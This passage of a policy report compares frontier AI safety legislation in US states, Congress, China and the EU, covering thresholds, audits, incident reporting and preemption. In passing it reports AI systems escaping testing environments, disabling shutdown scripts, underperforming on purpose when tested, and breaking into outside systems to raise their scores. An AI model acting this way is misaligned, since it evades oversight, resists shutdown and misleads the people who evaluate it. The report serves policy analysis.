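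Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But California's SB 53 does not require audits, so much of the demand for frontier auditors will come from Illinois. It is unclear whether an audit done only for Illinois would require registration in California, because auditors register by listing the California laws under which they work. Illinois's audits also begin a year before California's registration does.

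That gap may close. On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened another group of experts to consider how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. On 30 September he did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide how much of this happens.

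### What developers must do that they did not do already

In SB 53's findings, the California legislature wrote that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among those with similar approaches. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since a law that matched its own practice would require little change from it and bind its competitors. But its claim is consistent with the legislature's finding, and the experts' proposals also started from existing model cards.

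These companies' public documents changed little. The statutes added incident reports, confidential summaries about internal use and protection for safety staff. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also lets the attorney general bring a case against a company that exaggerates its precautions, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The statutes require more change from companies that had published less. Meta declined to join the EU's code of practice, but companies cannot decline to follow these statutes.

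SB 53 also makes a company's promises legally binding for as long as they remain in its framework. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers with increasingly powerful models would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. SB 53 only partly removes that incentive. Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model able to guide a novice to a working pathogen. The company would break the law by releasing one anyway, but would not break it if it first deleted that sentence and published the new framework with a justification. Journalists and rivals would notice, which may deter some companies, but the state could not object to the change.

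The penalty for breaking a framework also gives lawyers a reason to keep it vague. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test, with a stated pass mark, before every release. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring protocols precise enough for an outsider to check and a standard of reasonable care that did not depend on what the company had written, but SB 53 has neither requirement.

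Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by scoring SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found only partial or vague alignment. The analysis appeared ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses only the text, and its principles cover far more than catastrophic risk.

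Without audits, the attorney general has to learn of a breach from a company's own publications or from an employee who comes forward. An auditor can check the company's records to see whether it ran the promised tests before or after release, and whether it turned on the safeguards in its framework. Companies that expect an audit also have good reason to keep proper records. But auditors check compliance only with the law and the company's own framework, so if the framework is vague, they have little to test. Illinois's audits would be much more useful if New York's new office required precise frameworks, because the same few companies would have to write them.

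SB 813's verification organisations could go further, since they may judge whether a model is safer than the law requires. A cautious developer might well volunteer for this review to gain protection in court, but the developers whose models most need checking have the least reason to volunteer.

The first official evidence on SB 53 will be limited. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. California defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that the office could receive almost no reports even in a year when models broke into other companies' systems.

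## The US Congress: a broad draft bill and the FRONTIER Act taken out of it

Congress comes closest to offering a before-and-after comparison of the two kinds of law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Seven weeks later, they introduced a revised version of only its frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. Neither had become law by the start of December.

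### The broad draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was 269 pages long. Its first title dealt mostly with frontier models, and the other three covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It also included work on liquid cooling for computers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the draft would renew a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* says it would require employers to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs.

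The frontier title took its compute threshold and most of its framework rules from SB 53, but went further than any state on incidents and audits. Stolen weights, loss of control or a failure of a model's safety measures would have counted as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, though it is hard to fit into California's definition.

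A developer with revenue above $500 million would also have needed a review by an independent verification organisation every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would have licensed these verifiers. Unlike Illinois's auditors, they would have judged whether a developer's framework was good enough, so a company could have followed its bioweapons plan fully and still received a bad report because the plan was weak.

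The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, so a very useful model could have passed despite a substantial risk. A company that failed could have gone on selling the model, because a bad assessment was not an offence. The fines, up to $1 million a day, were for offences such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government.

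The draft included $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with the $15 million it currently receives, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the centre's new mandate, the frontier duties and the audits would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had a year to publish a framework and hire a verifier, so those duties would have applied for only about two years.

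### Why the sponsors split it

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The sponsors split it so that each committee would receive only the parts on its own subject. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9925, which the House also referred to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

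Splitting the draft solved a procedural problem but not the main political one, the dispute over preemption. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade union federation AFL-CIO were among the groups that scrutinised the preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." The disputed clause was in the draft's frontier title, and a version of it went into the FRONTIER Act.

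The frontier provisions attracted little notice in South Korea and Connecticut, but the frontier title in Congress was contentious because it would have taken power away from the states. Removing it probably helped the research and education bills.

### What changed in seven weeks

| | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and revenue above $50 million over three years |
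| Minimum standards for frameworks | Commerce Department may set them | A new under secretary must set them within 180 days |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier every six months | Yearly compliance audit; for the very largest, also a verifier's assessment at least every six months |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents that count without any harm | Stolen weights, loss of control, failed safety measures | Stolen weights, loss of control, dangerous deception by a model |
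| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | All laws specifically on model development | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

The power to suspend a model is the largest addition. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If officials learned, for example, that a company's unreleased model was breaking into hospital networks and that the company could not stop it, the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if there was no time for one. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported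 the order. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

An order would normally also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its output, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

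The same section also protects developers, because it would bar federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. That matters to companies that have already faced a less formal process. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

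Not all these improvements can be credited to the narrower format. The sponsors had also taken seven weeks of comments, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems a week before they introduced the bill. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an advanced system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. A revised broad bill might have gained the same emergency power. According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he thought it had flaws and would be a "heavy lift" to pass.

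The FRONTIER Act omits the draft's whistleblower section, which would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law and given double back pay to anyone wrongly dismissed. It also drops most of the regulator's legal foundation. The draft covered CAISI's duties, budget and hiring powers at length, whereas the FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out. The bill lets the under secretary collect fees to cover the cost of registering developers, but Trahan's summary lists no appropriation.

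The split may explain both losses. Workers would have taken retaliation complaints to the Labor Department, and CAISI would have reported to the Science Committee, so each subject partly belonged to another committee. A narrow bill is easier to pass because it leaves such matters out, but a safety regulator needs staff and informants. The verification rules in particular depend on the new office. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed one able to take clients, so a slow or understaffed office could postpone the strictest checks indefinitely.

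### Preemption and the two kinds of law

The draft was the third recent attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The first was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, proposed in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. The second, in the annual defence bill, also failed. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court to strike one down.

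Legislation and litigation threaten different kinds of law. The Justice Department's first target in court was Colorado's broad AI act, which includes rules against algorithmic discrimination. Frontier statutes contain less for the department to challenge, although developers could still contest their disclosure requirements.

Legislation is a greater danger to the frontier statutes. After the 99 to 1 vote, sponsors needed a version of preemption that fewer people would oppose, and the obvious way to get one was to spare laws about the use of AI. The draft displaced only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release, and that decision is the main subject of a frontier statute. It preserved general laws and any rule about activity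 from deployment onwards. Colorado's notices to job applicants and Connecticut's chatbot rules would have survived. Connecticut's duty to mark AI-generated images might not have survived, since Trahan's office said the draft would displace part of a similar California law, SB 942.

A state with a broad AI law would therefore have lost a section or two of it, while California's SB 53 would have lost nearly all its provisions. Trahan's office described the frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that Congress would copy their duties into federal law and state attorneys general could help enforce them. Critics quoted by Tech Times saw little difference between this and abolishing the statutes. California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, would have disappeared, with no federal replacement for smaller developers.

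The draft's preemption clause had no delayed start, so it would have applied from enactment, but companies would have had up to a year to publish federal frameworks. California's power to enforce SB 53 could have ended months before anything replaced the law.

The FRONTIER Act narrows preemption again, to new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause targets frontier statutes even more precisely, and Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill but asked Congress to make sure that state laws are not preempted before their federal replacements are ready, although the word "new" might suggest that laws already in force would survive. Connecticut's protection for frontier whistleblowers would probably survive, because the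 clause does not list retaliation.

Frontier rules are easy for Congress to take over because a handful of companies sell the same models nationwide, and one federal regulator could plausibly supervise them. Supporters of the federal bill see this as a reason to preempt state laws, and they have a point, because the July text requires more of the largest developers than any of the three state laws does. But a weak federal law can displace a state statute as easily as a strong one can, and the states would be bound by whatever text Congress finally passes.

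### A new Congress

In September Obernolte hoped for an Energy and Commerce hearing in November, after which the package could be reassembled into one bill for a floor vote in December. This would have let the committees deal with the parts separately before the frontier rules went back into a broad bill, a sensible way to get the advantages of both separate bills and a broad one. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards sooner.

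In October Anthropic offered members of Congress its own draft. CNA, citing Politico, reports that the draft would require testing and independent evaluation and override certain state laws, including California's. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model instead of issuing the order itself. Bullock thought the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

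The Democrats then won the November elections, giving them majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

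The preemption change would answer the states' main objection, but it would also remove much of what the bill offered its Republican sponsors and the companies. The July announcement had promised a "uniform national standard", but under Trahan's revision New York could still write rules tougher than the federal ones. The change would also cause disputes over which law is stricter, because a state law can be tougher than the federal law on deadlines and looser on audits.

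The same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, so this bill, like Trahan's text, could be the basis for a deal between the parties. Beyer co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began with more than two dozen House members from both parties.

A December vote on the combined package looks unlikely because its two authors disagree. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the committees, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Trahan can probably get a stricter bill through the House without Obernolte, but she will need Republican support to make it law.

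## China: separate AI measures and the comprehensive law that was proposed

China's regulators have worked subject by subject from the start, whereas Congress split a broad AI bill by subject in 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan used China as their example of this "vertical" approach. In 2023 the Chinese government announced that it would also prepare a single AI law, but it has never published a draft. China therefore has neither a frontier-only statute nor a frontier chapter in a broader law, and most of its official writing on AI catastrophes is voluntary guidance.

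### Five measures and one chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of this work and usually issues rules jointly with other ministries. These "measures" or "provisions" bind companies without a vote by the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). China Briefing describes them as part of a "regulatory chain" that began in 2021.

| Subject | In force | Main duties |
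|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | File the algorithm with the CAC; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | Verify users' identities; mark content that could mislead people |
| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Pass a security assessment; use lawful training data; answer for the output |
| Content labels | 1 September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata |
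| Human-like interaction services | 15 July 2026 | Identify risks to users and respond; protect minors |

Lanting, a fictional company in Hangzhou, builds an app for the Chinese public. Its chatbot answers questions, makes pictures and plays a character that users can befriend. The app also recommends other users' posts.

Lanting needs a security assessment before launch, because the generative AI measures require one for services that could influence public opinion. It must also file its algorithm with the CAC. For the assessment, it would test the chatbot against a national standard that mainly covers unlawful, discriminatory or politically unacceptable answers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), this standard is only recommended, while the one for content labels is mandatory. Even so, a company that ignored the recommended standard would have trouble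 persuading the regulator that its service was safe.

The CAC can use this process to hold back a product. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished the generative AI rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). No official in California, New York or Illinois has the power to approve a chatbot before launch.

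After launch, Lanting is responsible for what the chatbot produces. If it generates banned content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and inform the authorities. The company must also label the pictures and let users turn off the personalised feed.

The befriending feature falls under the newest measures, which five agencies published on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Chambers calls them a response to products such as AI companions and virtual idols. Lanting must promptly identify and respond to security risks that users face (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). It also cannot offer virtual partners to minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

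Lanting could complete all these steps without testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. The generative AI measures also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a more powerful model that Lanting keeps for its own researchers. China's regulators have more power over releases than American regulators do, but they created it mainly to control content.

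In March 2026 several regulators issued separate rules on ethics reviews, which come closer to covering research inside companies. Latham & Watkins reports that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, and that some high-risk activities affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts. Those high-risk categories relate more to companion chatbots than to bioweapons or loss of control.

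### The AI law in the government's plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes an annual plan of the laws and regulations it intends to draft. Its 2023 and 2024 plans included an AI law among the bills to prepare for the NPC's Standing Committee, but the 2025 plan did not. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, noted the change in the newspaper Legal Daily that May. Chambers concludes that the government had moved from a standalone law towards governing AI within the existing legal system.

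The State Council's 2026 plan, released on 11 May, partly revived the idea by promising in its preface to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Zhang (2026), in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, took this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law. However, China IP Law Update's full translation, *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission that year or the 28 that ministries were to prepare. The preface also promises better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so "comprehensive legislation" could mean a set of laws instead of a single one.

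The legislature has been just as cautious. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the NPC's own plans for 2025 and 2026 include AI legislation, but MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* reports that NPC chairman Zhao Leji promised only to step up research on the subject in 2026.

By November, officials at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, were talking about speeding up legislation covering the whole life of an AI model. One of them, Wang Ruomeng, also promised transition periods and test schemes for individual industries, and said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities (Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*). Three days later, the NPC's Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation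 and Antarctica. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports only one vote on AI at that meeting, to ratify the agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

### What the scholars proposed

Legal scholars wrote two complete drafts while the law was still in the State Council's plans. Neither is an official text.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the drafting of the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which DigiChina's *Forum* (August 2023) examined. It would have created a national AI office and a "negative list" of riskier kinds of AI that companies could not develop or offer without a permit. Developers of foundation models would have had to publish regular reports on their social responsibility and accept supervision by a body made up mainly of outsiders.

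The permit requirement would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047, which left developers to assess their own models before release. But the government would have decided which products to list as needing a permit. It could have listed models able to help with bioweapons, or it could have listed products that threatened public order and left frontier models out.

Law professors published the other draft on 16 March 2024 through an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law. In CSET's 2024 translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Article 1 lists promoting innovation first among the law's purposes. The draft reserved its heaviest duties for "critical AI", a category that included systems in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain scale. This is closer to the EU's approach, because a model's size could trigger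 duties regardless of its use.

Both drafts were horizontal laws that gave foundation models some special treatment, so a Chinese AI law based on either would probably have contained a frontier provision. AI Safety in China covered further expert drafts in October 2026, so scholars have not given up on the idea.

### The arguments for and against one law

Supporters of a single law want it to settle questions that the separate measures leave open. One Chinese proposal that Geopolitechs summarises would define illegal acts, specify who is liable and how victims are compensated, and set up a system of regulators. A statute would also carry heavier penalties. Ministries can impose only limited fines under their own rules, so the generative AI measures rely on existing laws for most punishments. Heavier penalties matter most for frontier developers, because a small fine would not deter a company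 that had spent billions on a model.

Experts quoted in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) argue that stronger laws on science and technology also foster innovation. Communist Party leaders had called for better legal governance, ethics rules and security measures in the field the previous October.

The case for waiting is based on China's experience with the internet. One contributor to a later DigiChina *Forum*, on the current five-year plan, explains that the state often puts off sweeping legislation until problems are visible, systematic and politically important. Permissive regulation helped China's internet companies grow, and the government has treated generative AI similarly. The same contributor admits that late, abrupt intervention can frighten investors.

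Waiting for visible problems makes sense for recommendation feeds or companion chatbots, where regulators can learn from early harm, but it works badly for catastrophic risk because the first visible problem could be the catastrophe. The NPC may be looking for a compromise. In April 2026 Wang Hongyu, a division chief in its Legislative Affairs Commission, set out his views on AI legislation in a journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) presents them as continuous with earlier policy but with new priorities.

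### Where severe risks appear

Chinese officials have written about loss of control for longer than some American legislators have. Their main document on it is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, wrote under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The first version, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that the second version was not binding, but thought it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

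TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, is more concrete. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke into outside systems to raise their scores. The last example fits the July attack on Hugging Face, though the framework names no company. It also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself, that agents could launch cyberattacks without being told to, and that users can strip the safety features from open-source models.

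The framework's principles on catastrophic risks call for research into norms that countries could agree on, and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The committee evidently thought that such a system still had to be built.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) | Binding, but without detailed duties for companies | State support for AI, ethics, risk prevention and security supervision |
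| Cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Binding | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Loss of control, self-improvement, autonomous attacks |
| Standard on agent safety | In preparation, would be mandatory | AI agents |
| Export controls (October 2026) | Draft, with binding registration in the meantime | Leading models and dangerous capabilities |

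An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which gives regulators a statutory basis for later AI rules, according to Legal 500. The article does not require developers to test or withhold anything.

The incident measures do place duties on companies. If one of Lanting's agents escaped from a test and broke into another firm's servers, Lanting would have to report a serious incident to the authorities but, as Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, not to the public. He also found no technical paper in which a Chinese developer disclosed such a break-in. That could mean none has happened, but many of these companies withhold details of their safety tests.

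The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued the policy on agents. According to The Standard, it requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and it leaves final decisions with users. The planned mandatory standard could turn some of this into testable requirements. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, thinks it would be the first of its kind in the world. AI Safety in China reports that TC260's earlier preparatory work concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, but also covered limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for humans to intervene.

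**Export controls.** The draft that most resembles a frontier rule comes from the ministries of commerce and of science and technology. On 16 October 2026 they proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights or source code of a model that meets any one of three tests:

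- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it ranks in the top ten of a domestic or international leaderboard.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked. Under either description of the rule, the leaderboard test could cover an efficient model that falls below SB 53's threshold.

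The draft would also ban the export of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. The commerce ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Companies have had to register exports of all the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

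These controls would restrict who gets Chinese technology, but they would not require a company to make its model safer. Lanting could train a model that excels at escaping sandboxes and use it in Hangzhou without breaching the controls. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers streamlined licences for other open-source exports. Several of China's strongest models are open, so these exemptions may matter more than the thresholds.

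### Rules that change without a vote

The main attraction of separate measures is speed. The CAC opened its consultation on human-like interaction services on 27 December 2025, and the rules took effect less than seven months later, whereas the EU took years to agree on its AI Act.

Regulators can weaken their rules just as fast. The CAC's first draft on generative AI, from April 2023, gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version, published that July, dropped the deadline. No legislature had to approve the change. The European Commission can similarly loosen its guidance on the AI Act, but the duties in Article 55 would remain.

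Official attention to severe risks has grown so far. Loss of control was a scenario in the 2024 framework and became the subject of government policy in May 2026, and officials had begun drafting the agent standard by September. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. But the government is also pushing AI into every industry, and no statute would stop it from setting aside the agent standard if it decided that safety rules were slowing that campaign.

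Incident reports go to the authorities and companies need not publish their safety tests, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if regulators relaxed their supervision. Wang Ruomeng has called for developers to disclose incidents, which would help if it became a binding rule. Biological weapons remain a clearer gap, because the mandatory standard in preparation is about AI agents, and a chatbot can explain how to grow a pathogen without being an agent.

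## Who is covered: compute, revenue and spending thresholds

China's draft export controls use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to help determine which models need an export licence. The frontier provisions of the EU, South Korea and the American states use compute thresholds to decide which developers have safety duties. American legislators combine the compute threshold with a revenue test, and in Congress with a spending test, so that a small company just above the compute threshold has lighter duties than Google.

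| Law | Training computation | Revenue or spending | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | Provider may contest; Commission may designate smaller models |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | None | Most advanced technology; broad and serious risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10^26 | Large developer: above $500 million a year | None |
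| Connecticut's SB 5 | Above 10^26 | Large developer: above $500 million a year | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Above 10^26 | Any frontier developer: above $50 million a year. Large: above $500 million | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Large: above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over three years. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | None |

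In the four states, a developer above the compute threshold has some duties regardless of revenue, and the $500 million test only determines whether it has the heavier ones. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft in Congress instead required a company to have $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act dropped that requirement for its lightest tier.

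Developers have to work out their own training computation. The European Commission suggests two methods in its guidelines. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. At half their peak speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about three months to perform 10^26 operations and about nine days for 10^25. The second method, for ordinary large text models, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and then by six. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to 3 × 10^25 operations. Providers must make the estimate before the main training run starts, and it should be accurate to within 30%.

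### Three imagined developers

Suppose three companies sell their models in the EU, South Korea and the four American states. Arden has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $200 million a year. Birk has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $300 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over the past three years. Calder has also trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but it earns $5 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development over the same three years.

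| Law | Arden | Birk | Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure it | Same as Arden | Same as Arden |
| South Korea | None | Manage risks and report to the minister, if the other tests are met | Same as Birk |
| California | None | Model reports, incident reports, no retaliation | Also a published framework and summaries of internal-use risks |
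| New York, from 2027 | None | Model reports, incident reports | Also a published framework and ownership filings |
| Illinois, from 2027 | None | Model reports, incident reports | Also ownership filings, and from 2028 a framework and yearly audit |
| Connecticut | None | No retaliation | Also an anonymous reporting channel |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | None | Model reports, incident reports | Also a framework and a verifier every six months |
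| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None | Model reports, incident reports, framework, yearly audit, registration | Also a licensed verifier |

Arden has frontier duties only in the EU, and it could contest them under the European Commission's *Article 52* when it notifies the Commission of its model. Its best argument would be that 3 × 10^25 FLOP no longer puts a model among the most advanced. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, and will consider benchmark scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold. Arden could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to meet the duties. It would have to comply while it waited for an answer.

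This moving standard has the same flaw as South Korea's condition about advanced technology, because a model does not become less dangerous when stronger ones appear. Even if the Commission accepts Arden's argument, it can remedy this by designating the model later on other grounds.

Birk's duties vary the most. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have covered Birk fully, because the act's threshold was $100 million and Birk's training run would cost more than $200 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Under the amended act, Birk does not have to write a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require one, plus a yearly audit, because of Birk's spending. If Birk had spent $900 million instead of $1.5 billion, it would have to file only the model and incident reports.

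Calder has the full set of duties nearly everywhere. Lori Trahan's office explains that each tier of the FRONTIER Act includes every duty of the tiers below it. If Calder had spent $9 billion, it would avoid the verifier but still need the yearly audit.

### How many real developers

The EU's 10^23 rule of thumb for general-purpose models covers far more developers than any other threshold. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For most of these models, developers have only the lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

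Counts of developers above the higher thresholds are much rougher. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of models with systemic risk as "a handful of companies". That number must have grown, because 2,500 H100 chips running for three months can reach 10^25 FLOP, and dozens of companies can rent that many. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is 15 to 30 developers worldwide, including Mistral and the larger Chinese laboratories. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, which should make such estimates unnecessary.

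Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten American frontier companies is a reasonable guide to how many meet the 10^26 compute threshold, with perhaps a few more in China. Nearly all the American companies presumably also meet the $500 million revenue threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts and Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each report more than $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also have billions in revenue. The heavier state duties therefore probably apply to between five and eight American companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post by the policy group Canary, puts the number of companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier at roughly five.

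In January 2026, the South Korean ministry counted no models that qualified. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the 10^26 compute threshold, ten times the EU's, means very few ever will. That seems too pessimistic about the threshold, since xAI had probably passed it by 2025. The ministry's other two conditions do more to limit how many models qualify.

**Chinese open-weight laboratories.** Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but it is hard to tell which thresholds they cross. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. By the Commission's formula, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or half the EU threshold. DeepSeek and rivals such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since released larger models, and outsiders often have to guess how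 much computation went into training them.

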